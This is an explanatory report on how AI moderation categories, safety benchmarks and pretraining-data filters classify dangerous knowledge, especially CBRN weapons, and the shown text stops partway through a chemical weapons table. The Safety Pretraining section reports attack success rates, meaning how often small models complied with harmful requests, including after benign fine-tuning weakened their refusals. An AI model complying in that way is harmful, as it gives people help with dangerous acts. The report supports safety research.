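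Officials at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had a similar dispute with larger consequences. In 2025 NIH leaders asked one of the agency's institutes to list projects that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that gives pathogens new and dangerous properties. The institute's staff drew up a list, then removed projects they judged not to meet the definition. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called that judgement inappropriate and said it had ordered the institute to submit the full list for a temporary pause. The Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among more than 40 suspended awards. Tuberculosis kills many people, but its prominence on a list of pandemic dangers is odd because it spreads slowly and doctors can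 treat it.

Experts continued to disagree after a broader policy in July 2026. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control of such research, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Their objections are partly about values, since people who fear a pandemic equally can disagree about how much useful research to give up to make one less likely.

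### What shared condemnation leaves open

Condemning the outcome removes one dispute that troubles moderators, over whether the supposed harm is a harm at all. It does not show which pieces of knowledge contribute to that outcome, and evidence on this is hard to collect. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether chatbots refuse dangerous biological questions, cites a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without a language model. The trial found no statistically significant uplift overall, but so many people in both groups failed to finish that it could easily have missed one, and there were signs of uplift on individual steps. People who think language models are dangerous and people who doubt it could both cite this result.

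Experts can agree more easily if they keep to the clearest cases. Fifteen specialists wrote the 542 questions in BioTIER, and each question needed consensus approval in three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues nevertheless describe the threshold of risk as "a gradient, not a solid line". Their procedure shows that specialists can agree on several hundred examples, but not how often they disagree, because it excluded disputed questions. Test makers lose little by leaving out a disputed question, but a developer who leaves a disputed document out of training data is already treating it as dangerous.

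## How did AI safety standards get their categories?

AI companies first moderated their chatbots much as platforms moderated posts, and many of their categories resemble those in the platforms' rulebooks. Companies facing the same kinds of abuse could easily draw up similar lists, so the resemblance does not prove copying. But in some cases, the people who wrote the categories recorded what they had read.

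### OpenAI's moderation categories

OpenAI built a classifier to check what customers typed into its models and what the models wrote back. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier's taxonomy. The five main categories are sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Online platforms also police all five, but the link is only a close resemblance. Markov and colleagues mention YouTube and Reddit as examples of large moderation systems, not as sources for the categories. They explain that they designed the taxonomy to fit their data, much of which came from an American context.

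None of the five categories deals with weapons. "Violence" covers text that depicts or supports physical violence, except for neutral depictions in context. A calmly written method for producing a toxin does neither. The taxonomy grades severity because a call to kill members of a group can have different consequences from calling them dishonest. But its most severe grades cover sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence, and don't measure how many people a text could help someone kill.

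The team's method of collecting training examples also favoured the kinds of harm already on its list. The team ran an existing version of the classifier over customers' text, and people then labelled the passages it had flagged or classified with low confidence, along with a random sample. This finds rare examples of listed harms efficiently, but requests for help with weapons would have turned up mostly by chance, and the labellers had no category for them.

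OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced additional categories in September 2024, and the company's current developer guide lists 13. None mentions chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The closest are "illicit", which covers advice or instructions on committing illicit acts, and "illicit/violent", which covers such text when it also refers to violence or obtaining a weapon.

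The classifier would probably flag many plain requests for help with a nerve agent under one of these categories. But the guide's example of an illicit phrase is "how to shoplift", so the label alone would be little guide to how dangerous a text is. The accompanying score measures the classifier's confidence that a text belongs to the category, not how much damage the text could do. A published paper on making a virus spread more easily gives no advice on breaking the law, so it may fit neither category.

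OpenAI offers the classifier free to companies that want to enforce their own policies, and advises them to treat its scores as signals rather than automatic decisions. Broad categories may be good enough for this. Markov and colleagues also foresaw that developers could use such classifiers to filter training datasets, where the missing distinctions matter more.

### Llama Guard

In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model, or classifier that checks the prompts and answers of a deployed chatbot. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes reusing online content-moderation tools as "a reasonable starting point" but lists four shortcomings: the tools do not distinguish a user's words from a chatbot's, each enforces a fixed policy, developers cannot retrain them, and they use small models. All four concern how the tools work, not whether their categories leave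 out dangerous subjects.

The first complaint shows that while a platform mostly judges what users say, a chatbot company also has to judge what its own product says. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, but the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning.

Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. The weapons category listed explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons as examples of illegal weapons. It covered statements that encouraged or could help with "specific crimes", including instructions for making a weapon. This improved on OpenAI's 2022 list, but it put pathogens and unlicensed pistols in the same category without distinguishing their severity.

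Inan and colleagues describe their list as a sample taxonomy drawn from risk categories commonly considered for language models. Its weapons and drugs categories resemble Meta's rules on restricted goods for Facebook. Some internal influence is therefore plausible, but the resemblance is not proof of it.

The training data contained few examples about weapons. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and the same number of responses. Of the prompts, 166 (about 1.2%) concerned guns and illegal weapons, compared with 3,915 for criminal planning. The team kept a quarter of the data for testing, which left roughly 125 prompts and 165 responses to train the model on the weapons category, some of them presumably about guns.

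Llama Guard can be adapted to other purposes because it takes its category definitions as input, along with the text it classifies. A developer can therefore replace the definitions without retraining the model. In principle, a developer could add a category for work on dangerous pathogens, but would first have to write the definition.

### MLCommons and its reading list

The clearest documented link between platform rules and an AI standard comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers best known for measuring the speed of AI systems. In April 2024 it published version 0.5 of a safety benchmark, a standard test of how chatbots respond to prompts about hazardous subjects. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small group wrote most of the taxonomy over ten weeks, with comments from a larger working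 group. The group reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, 50 datasets, 50 papers, and more than ten sets of community guidelines from industry organisations that do "trust and safety", the work of writing and enforcing rules such as Facebook's. It also interviewed 12 experts from civil society.

The platforms' guidelines were therefore a source, but a small part of the reading. Criminal law seems to have shaped the categories at least as much. A hazard could qualify if the activity is widely recognised around the world as illegal, and Vidgen and colleagues point to the *Model Codes for Post-Conflict Criminal Justice*, a set of model laws for countries rebuilding their legal systems after a war. Three of the 13 categories are accordingly "violent crimes", "non-violent crimes" and "sex-related crimes".

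A hazard could also qualify because it posed a particularly high risk to society. Vidgen and colleagues give the example of information that helps develop indiscriminate weapons. This criterion is closer to the reason for filtering training data than anything in the OpenAI or Llama Guard categories. But a hazard that qualified became one of 13 categories, ranked no higher than defamation.

Vidgen and colleagues also compared their taxonomy with 17 others, ten of which belonged to safety filters. Six of the ten had no category that matched indiscriminate weapons. These six included Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Google's Perspective API, which detects rude comments. The other four matched only through headings such as "violence" and "criminal planning". Two of the research taxonomies had headings that named chemical or biological weapons. One of these, a survey of AI developers' acceptable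 use policies, also included gain-of-function research.

The comparison required some debatable judgements. Vidgen and colleagues matched indiscriminate weapons to Llama Guard's categories for violence and crime. They put Llama Guard's "Guns & Illegal Weapons" category under non-violent crimes, even though its definition is where Llama Guard mentions biological agents. If specialists cannot easily match two lists, a developer that combines training labels from several lists is likely to treat different harms as the same.

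Version 0.5 was a trial, and its makers warned against using it to judge whether a system was safe. They left out specialist terms so that they could publish the prompts, and they assumed that malicious users would have little knowledge of how to cause harm. A test like this can show whether a chatbot refuses a blunt request for bomb-making instructions, but it shows much less about whether the chatbot would help a trained chemist cause harm.

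AI companies and the standard also influenced each other. According to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024), MLCommons graded the chatbots' responses with a version of Llama Guard adapted to the new taxonomy. Meta then adopted the taxonomy for later versions of Llama Guard. NVIDIA's page on Llama Guard 4 lists the 13 MLCommons categories plus one for abuse of tools that run code. Llama Guard and MLCommons therefore do not provide independent judgements about which categories matter.

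### The twelve hazards of AILuminate

MLCommons released version 1.0 under the name AILuminate in December 2024, in partnership with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops tools for testing AI. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) divides 12 hazards into three groups.

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons (CBRNE) |
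| Nonphysical | intellectual property; defamation; nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | specialised advice (on elections, finance, health and law); sexual content |

Physical hazards can lead to bodily harm. Nonphysical hazards are unlikely to, but may lead to crime or other damage. Contextual hazards depend on the product, and a company may leave them out of its tests. Sexual content, for example, would be unacceptable in a chatbot for children but might be the purpose of one for adults.

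The weapons category uses the abbreviation CBRNE, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. Its examples are nerve gas, anthrax, cobalt bombs, fission bombs and cluster munitions. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many countries ban them because they kill civilians indiscriminately. They therefore fit a category of indiscriminate weapons, but unlike some pathogens, they cannot spread from one victim to the next. A developer worried about catastrophic risk would probably want to treat pathogens far more strictly, and this category provides no way to specify that.

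The definition is also narrow in that it covers only help with creating such weapons. In version 0.5, Vidgen and colleagues put encouragement to use them under violent crimes. This division makes sense for testing chatbots, but a developer who filtered only for the weapons category might miss text about obtaining or releasing an agent.

Hacking appears under nonviolent crimes, alongside fraud, theft, arson, vandalism and the illegal manufacture of firearms. Most hacking is nonviolent, but an attack that shut down a power grid or a group of hospitals could kill people. On a literal reading, that attack would fall in the same category as a stolen password, within a group of hazards unlikely to cause physical harm.

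The grading gives all hazards equal weight. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, and the overall score is the percentage of responses that break the rules. A chatbot earns the top grade, "Excellent", if no more than 0.1% of its responses, or 12, break the rules. In principle, all 12 could be about weapons of mass destruction. This would show up in the separate grade for weapons, since 12 failures in 1,000 is 1.2%, but a buyer who looked only at the overall grade would miss it.

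The human labels would also be of limited use for a filter. Ghosh and colleagues had three people judge whether each sampled response was unacceptable under any category, and took the majority view. The judges did not have to say which category applied. For the hazard grades, the researchers assumed that a bad response belonged to the same category as its prompt. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to recognise unacceptable answers in general, but not specifically those about weapons.

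### Common and uncommon knowledge

AILuminate's most useful guidance for judging dangerous knowledge is in its instructions to the people labelling responses. Under these instructions, a chatbot may provide common knowledge (generic, high-level information that is too indirect to act on) unless the user shows malicious intent. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a chatbot should generally have the same latitude as a search engine, except with especially hazardous material, such as bomb recipes, even when people can find it online.

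A chatbot must not provide uncommon knowledge that enables criminal or dangerous activity, even if the user seems harmless. Knowledge can be uncommon because it is classified, unpublished or obscure. A chatbot can also go beyond common knowledge by combining available information into a plan of action, which brings the rule close to the idea of uplift.

Applying the rule to training data is harder. An obscure technical paper would count as uncommon, so a filter could remove it. But synthesis happens after training, when the model combines what it learned from many documents. A developer who applied the rule to one document at a time could keep 50 ordinary texts that together contain everything needed for a forbidden answer. Removing all 50 would probably be worse, because each might be a normal part of a chemistry course.

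Applying the rule also takes expertise, since a lay labeller may not know whether a technique is in every textbook or known to only a few specialists. MLCommons recognised a similar problem with suicide and self-harm, and commissioned psychiatrists at Stanford to identify unacceptable responses that an average labeller might miss. Labellers must also treat truly ambiguous content as benign, and flag it for review if they cannot decide. This keeps a benchmark from penalising chatbots for innocent answers, but in a training filter it would let more dangerous material through.

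Ghosh and colleagues write that the AILuminate taxonomy applies to responses from AI systems and "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". They follow a distinction used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and a risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. The taxonomy therefore identifies potential sources of harm without estimating how likely or severe the harm would be. Peter Mattson, one of the project's chairs, described its subject as "AI product safety" in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), and called it "near-term, practical, business value oriented". Its makers did not design the categories for managing catastrophic risk, though a developer might use them that way.

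MLCommons released version 1.1 of the AILuminate benchmark in February 2025, adding French (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). But MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* still lists 12 hazard categories.

### Government lists of risks

Governments, by contrast, drew up their lists to get developers to manage the risks of a whole model, including risks that no single answer reveals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, in July 2024. The profile is voluntary guidance on 12 risks, which range from weapons and privacy to environmental damage and false statements that a model presents with confidence. It puts attacks on computer systems under information security, so hacking does not share a category with vandalism. It also lists hateful and violent content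 separately from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

NIST's April 2024 draft called the weapons risk "CBRN Information". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on epidemics and biological threats, advised the agency to refer to CBRN capabilities instead and to consider separating the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. There is a good case for both changes. "Information" is too narrow because a model might help someone design a molecule or work out why an experiment failed without disclosing any secret. The four domains also present different obstacles to an attacker. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials that governments guard closely, whereas a small amount of a pathogen can multiply.

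NIST partly adopted the first change. The final version calls the risk "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and covers design capabilities as well as access to information. It also discusses specialised AI tools for chemical and biological design, which may provide help that ordinary language models cannot. But NIST kept all four domains in one category. That does little harm in a document that lists risks for companies to consider. In a training filter, though, it would push developers towards using the same threshold for nuclear physics and virology.

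NIST has since helped with work on a single domain, chemistry. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark from the company Scale AI that tests how chatbots handle chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate research or an attack. Experts from a NIST centre and elsewhere in the US government advised on the benchmark's scope and its taxonomy of questions.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a much shorter list. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter concerns the most capable models. Developers who sign that chapter must always assess four systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society on a large scale:

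- CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over an AI system
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The EU's list separates catastrophes from ordinary offences more clearly than the others do. It leaves out defamation, sexual content and copyright, although developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Its definition of CBRN risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the damage they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. This definition describes uplift without using the word, and it covers obtaining and releasing weapons, which AILuminate's definition omits.

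The code mentions filtering training data as one possible safety measure, but its definitions describe what a finished model enables people to do. It provides no method for deciding whether a single document significantly lowers a barrier.

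## Which categories do developers use to filter training data?

Companies that train large models have published little about which text they remove. Developers of open datasets and research systems have published much more, and most of their filters target sexual content, swearing and hate. OpenAI has said that it also filters out weapons knowledge, but it has described that filter only briefly.

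### OpenAI's weapons filter

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model used in ChatGPT, lists kinds of material that OpenAI tried to remove from the training data, including child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN. To filter the data, OpenAI used its Moderation API, a classifier it also offers to customers, and "safety classifiers" that it did not describe. The Moderation API probably removed little of the CBRN material, because its published categories did not yet cover weapons or illicit instructions.

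OpenAI described its targets as "harmful content or information hazards". An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm, so by naming it separately, OpenAI acknowledged that a weapons protocol is a different kind of problem from an abusive post. But OpenAI did not rank its targets by severity or say whether it removed CBRN text at a lower threshold than hateful text.

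OpenAI also played down filtering. It believed that most of the effective safety work happens after pretraining, because filtering the data alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". This is a fair point about insults, which depend heavily on who is speaking to whom. It is also easier to accept for a model that OpenAI runs on its own computers, where it can check every prompt and answer.

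OpenAI had no such control over gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights it released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered the models' training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. OpenAI could therefore run its weapons filters separately from those for hate and violence, which a developer must be able to do to set different thresholds for them. The emphasis on biology suggests that OpenAI did not treat the four CBRN domains as equally important.

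The model card offers only indirect evidence on how well the filter worked. OpenAI's staff trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and the company's safety advisers concluded that it still fell short of the "High" capability threshold for biology and chemistry. The test did not include an unfiltered version of the model, so it cannot separate the effect of the filter from the limits of a fairly small model. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored nearly as high.

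Neither document includes hacking among its examples, although OpenAI also tested gpt-oss for dangerous cyber capability. Removing hacking knowledge would be awkward, since the company trained these models with a focus on code, and good programmers know much of what attackers know about software.

### What other developers have disclosed

Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic data filtering for safety. It is harder to find out what they filter for. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and datasets. They placed Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 3 under "safety policy", meaning the developers relied on their own judgement of what was harmful. Google, for example, wrote in its 2023 report on Gemini that it filtered out harmful content "based on our policies". For ten other models, including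 GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, they recorded no mention of a strategy for removing harmful text.

Those reports date from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to current practice. The survey could also have missed some weapons filtering, because Stranisci and Hardmeier were interested in harm to groups that suffer discrimination and searched the reports for words such as "toxic", "hate" and "stereotype". A sentence about removing work on nerve agents might contain none of them. Their finding about openness is more reliable. Developers published filtering methods and results more readily a few years ago, while recent reports tend to give a generic sentence or two.

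The *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026 is an exception because it names its filter categories, which are personal data and "not safe for work" material. It also has separate sections on how Reflection, the company that built Beam, tested the finished model for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, but it does not name these catastrophic risks as filter categories. Tests can show a developer that a model has learned dangerous information, but only after that information is in the weights, and Beam's weights are open to anyone.

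### Word lists, blocked addresses and toxicity classifiers

Open datasets are easier to examine. Their builders start with pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and clean them with a few simple methods.

| Method | Example | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | C4, the dataset behind Google's T5 model | text containing a word on a list of obscenities |
| Blocked addresses | RefinedWeb, used for the Falcon models | pages from listed websites |
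| Toxicity classifier | The Pile and Dolma | text that resembles profanity or abusive online comments |
| Quality classifier | GPT-3's training data | text unlike Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users recommended |

A list of blocked web addresses could exclude sites that publish bomb-making instructions effectively and with little effort. It would be of little use against dangerous papers in scientific journals, because blocking a journal's address removes everything the journal has published.

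Stranisci and Hardmeier tried seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They looked at sentences and documents that mentioned a person their database could identify. Two of the filters were word lists. The most common matches were sexual words for the list used in C4, and included "slave" and "married to" for a list of hate terms. Those two terms must also appear in many history pages and wedding notices.

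The toxicity classifiers disagreed too. The Pile's classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's flagged. Both supposedly detect harmful language, so a developer who picks one over the other is choosing a category, perhaps without realising it.

The quality classifiers did worst at removing harmful text. One of them, trained to prefer pages like those that Reddit users recommended, kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that the other filters flagged as harmful. The flagged sentences' share of the text therefore rose by about a quarter (0.693 / 0.55 ≈ 1.26). Stranisci and Hardmeier did not test weapons knowledge, but it is likely to pass the quality classifiers at an even higher rate, because a preference for text that resembles an encyclopaedia would not exclude a well-written paper on toxins.

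### Whose text the filters remove

The same experiment measured how often each filter removed mentions of different groups of people. The obscenity list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries, or from minorities such as African Americans, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. Every word list and toxicity classifier removed mentions of some group of women at the highest rate, though for one classifier the differences were tiny.

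Pornography explains part of the gap. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was "pornographic actor", which was not among the most common occupations before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad, but point out that it makes certain women less visible in the data. The quality classifiers, by contrast, removed men more often. These figures cover only people listed in a public database that contains far more men and Westerners than others, so they provide little evidence about people who are not well known.

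A weapons filter could have similar side effects. If it removed many papers on Ebola, for example, a model would learn less about the countries that have had outbreaks and the doctors who treated patients there. A developer would notice such losses only by counting them, and counting swear words or slurs would not reveal them.

### HarmFormer and the intent of a page

Keyword filters cannot distinguish a page that promotes suicide from one that helps prevent it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper, tries to solve this problem by sorting pages by intent across five areas of harm. Within each area, a page is Safe if it is unrelated to the harm, Topical if it discusses the harm neutrally or usefully, and Toxic if it promotes the harm or helps people do it. The paper recommends removing Toxic pages and keeping Topical ones.

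| Area of harm | Examples of Topical pages | Examples of Toxic pages | F1 score for Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | neutral accounts of extremism | praise for terrorism | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | studies of conspiracy theories | false health claims | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | sexual health advice | exploitative material | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | ethical hacking tutorials | guides to financial fraud | 0.76 |
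| Self-inflicted harm | recovery programmes | pages that romanticise suicide | 0.88 |

The last column gives F1 scores for HarmFormer, the classifier the team trained to apply the taxonomy. An F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged pages that belong to the category) with recall (the share of pages in the category that the classifier finds). A perfect classifier scores 1.

Ethical hackers break into computer systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. They use largely the same techniques as criminals. Their tutorials are sensible to leave on the web, and a language model trained on them could help defenders. Mendu and colleagues found that hacking made up 33% of the Toxic text about illegal activities, so their filter would remove some hacking guides and keep others that might teach a model just as much. The guides differ in their stated purpose,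 and a user can state a different purpose in a prompt.

None of the five areas is devoted to weapons. A manual for terrorists would probably count as Toxic under violence or illegal activities. But a published experiment on making a pathogen spread more easily would be Safe or at most Topical, so a developer following the team's advice would keep it in the training data.

The team started with a million random pages from Common Crawl and used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a deliberately over-inclusive prompt, to narrow them to about 50,000 that might involve some harm. Two in-house specialists then labelled 491 selected pages, and their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha. This is good for long web pages, and it suggests that trained people can recognise intent fairly consistently.

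Specialists could not label millions of pages, so the team wrote a second prompt that told GPT-4o how to apply the taxonomy. On the 491 pages, GPT-4o found 79% of the Toxic ones, and 87% of the pages it labeled Toxic were correctly labeled. The team then used GPT-4o to label three million pages and trained HarmFormer, which is much smaller and cheaper to run, on about 253,000 of them. HarmFormer's overall F1 score for Toxic pages was 0.85, but this measures agreement with GPT-4o's labels. Its agreement with the specialists is probably lower, since GPT-4o made mistakes.

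Many of the errors involved news. A page that reports a racist speech contains racist language, and both GPT-4o and HarmFormer were poor at distinguishing reporting from endorsement. This helps explain the low score for hate and violence.

Mendu and colleagues also gave the same written prompt to other language models. Google's Gemini 2 Flash detected 55% of the Toxic pages, the smaller Gemma 2 detected 23%, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 detected 3%. The comparison is unfair to these models because the team had tuned the wording for GPT-4o, but a developer who borrowed the definitions and used a different model could still end up with a very different filter.

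The team also used the labels to estimate how much harmful text the usual datasets contain. Toxic pages made up 4.1% of the Common Crawl sample and 3.9% of the sample from FineWeb, an open dataset that its builders had already filtered. Sexual pages were less than half as common in FineWeb (0.9% against 2.2%), but pages encouraging self-harm were more common (1.6% against 0.9%). These differences would be expected if FineWeb's filters reduced the harm they targeted and missed the rest, though the comparison is rough because other kinds of filtering also changed the mix of pages.

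Topical pages made up another 10.6% of FineWeb. A developer who removed them along with the Toxic ones could lose as much as 14.5% of the dataset, including many pages on law, health and history. This is a strong reason to separate Topical from Toxic pages when the concern is hate or self-harm. The team left the experiment of training a model only on the pages HarmFormer keeps for later work, so the effect on the model is still unknown.

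### Safety Pretraining and the suitability of a text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), a group led from Carnegie Mellon University, went further and trained models on the filtered text. They scored web pages from 0 to 5, with higher scores for less safe text. They instructed a language model to judge whether a text was appropriate for "public use, educational environments, or general audiences". Each text received the highest score for which it qualified.

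| Score | Examples of what earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | nothing unsuitable, even for children |
| 1 | mild swearing; references to alcohol |
| 2 | minor insults; financial or medical advice without a disclaimer |
| 3 | stereotypes; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime |
| 4 | slurs; extremist beliefs; detailed references to illegal activities |
| 5 | hate speech; violent threats; instructions for illegal or harmful acts |

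The scale resembles a film rating. It would probably give a bomb-making manual a 5, but it would give the same score to a hateful rant that teaches nothing about making weapons. A history of the Second World War could get a 3 for mentioning weapons. A paper on growing a dangerous bacterium contains no insults, threats or adult themes, so it could get a 0 unless the scoring model recognised the procedure as harmful.

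The scoring model also had to give a short reason, and the instructions listed "WMD" (weapons of mass destruction), "hate speech" and "financial advice" as examples. A developer could use these reasons to pick out weapons text, but would find little of the technical literature if the scoring model did not rate it as harmful.

Maini and colleagues treated scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the correct answers. To score text more cheaply, they combined two smaller classifiers and took the higher of their two scores. Together, the classifiers found 95.4% of the text that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more, and 74.8% of the text it had scored 3 or more. Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard model, found 10.4% and 26.5%, and the profanity checker that The Pile's builders had used found 3.1% and 9.3%. Llama Guard's makers never meant it to flag mild swearing, which partly explains its gap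 on text scored 1 or more. Its gap on text scored 3 or more is more worrying for anyone who hopes to reuse a guard model as a training filter.

Taking the higher score also meant removing more harmless text. Some of the models the team tried scored harmless text far too high. One gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation, because the article jokingly described the sun as a ball of fire. Another gave a page of Christmas worksheets for young children a 3 for "illegal activity". The team used neither model in its final filter.

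The 0-to-5 score does not identify the kind of harm, so Maini and colleagues also published a "safety report card" that counts harmful phrases in a dataset. It uses the 14 categories in Meta's later guard models, which come largely from MLCommons. The team listed phrases for each category and searched the dataset for exact matches. The list for indiscriminate weapons includes "nuclear fission", which appears in physics textbooks, as well as "grenade launcher" and "mass destruction". The self-harm list includes "do it yourself" and "suicide hotline".

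Such counts can show that one dataset contains more violent language than another. They reveal very little about dangerous knowledge, because news reports and novels often use these phrases and a specialist may describe a technique without using any of them.

### Training only on the safest text

To avoid discarding everything that scored above 0, Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite pages scored 1 to 3 in gentler forms, such as a lesson, a podcast or a conversation between parent and child. They turned pages scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into short moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag into unsafe text so that the finished model could avoid answers likely to need one.

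The rewriting instructions were to keep as much knowledge as possible and not to eliminate any ideas. This is a good policy for a page about a lynching, since children should learn about the crime without learning to approve of it. It would not work for a weapons protocol, because a model trained on the rewritten text would still learn the procedure.

The team trained models with 1.7 billion weights, which is very small by current standards. It then trained each model in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Finally, it trained them briefly on school mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows each model's attack success rate, which is how often it complied with harmful requests after all this training.

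| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Text scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above, plus moral lessons | 23.0% |
| The above, plus warning tags and steering | 8.3% |

These figures come from the charts in the paper's first version (April 2025). The text of that version gives 20.0% for the model with moral lessons, and its abstract gives 8.4% for the last row. The version Maini and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year also reports a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%.

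The second row is surprising because the model that had seen only the safest text complied more often than the model that had seen everything. The team suggests that it had not learned how to respond to unsafe material because it had never seen any. This is plausible, but a gap of five percentage points between two small models is modest evidence. The refusal training also hid the problem before the mathematics, when even the model with unfiltered pretraining complied with only 1.6% of the requests.

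The filter did little damage to general ability. The model trained only on text scored 0 averaged 42.7% on nine standard tests, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues still warn that training on such a narrow range of text risks a serious loss of factual knowledge. Their results show little sign of this, but they did not test specialist subjects, where a loss would be easier to miss.

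The attack success rate, which rose to 43.8%, measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, and many of those need no special knowledge. Maini and colleagues describe a similar model that wrote a defamatory article about a president and planned a campaign to mock overweight people. Any fluent model can do that, whatever data its developers removed. A weapons filter is meant to leave a model unable to give useful help even when it complies. The attack success rate doesn't measure that ability, so the rise is not proof that filtering makes weapons risks worse. The filter in this experiment was also extremely broad. It removed text for mild swearing but may have kept technical papers that a weapons filter would target.

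## How do weapons controls and research rules classify dangerous knowledge?

Governments were classifying weapons-relevant materials, experiments and documents long before language models existed. Some of their systems list dangerous materials, such as nerve agents and pathogens. Others describe risky kinds of research or restrict information because of its legal status. These systems usually draw on far more weapons expertise than moderation categories do, but they were designed for factories, laboratories and exporters, not for sorting billions of pages of published text.

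### Which weapons count

"Weapons of mass destruction" has no single definition. In 1948 a United Nations commission used the term for atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. US criminal law also includes ordinary bombs and grenades, so prosecutors could charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction in 2013, after two pressure-cooker bombs killed three people.

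The practical reasons to include high explosives are that terrorists use them far more often than pathogens or nerve agents and that a truck bomb can kill hundreds of people. But armies use explosives in every war, so a definition that includes them no longer covers only the weapons that most countries have agreed to treat differently. A bomb's damage also depends on how much explosive it contains, while a pathogen can multiply in its victims. This difference is a reason to give explosives their own category and threshold in a training filter, rather than include them in a single CBRNE hazard like AILuminate's.

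Politicians can also widen the term. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order designating illicit fentanyl and its core precursors as weapons of mass destruction (DEA, *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, 2025). Writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Jacobson (2025) noted that no US president had classified a narcotic this way before. Trump justified the order with an estimate of up to 300,000 deaths a year, but about 42,000 people died from fentanyl and similar opioids in the 12 months to April 2025. In *When Is a Drug a Weapon?*, Del Terzo and Dunne (2025) discuss how the label could affect the military's role at home and asset seizures if courts accept it, but these legal questions have little bearing on training data. Fentanyl is also a common hospital painkiller, so a developer that copied the designation would start removing papers on anaesthesia.

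### Chemicals on a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors check. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the treaty. The table simplifies the criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*.

| Schedule | Toxicity and other properties | Peaceful use |
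|---|---|---|
| 1 | "would" enable use as a weapon | little or none |
| 2 | "could" enable use as a weapon | some, but not in large commercial quantities |
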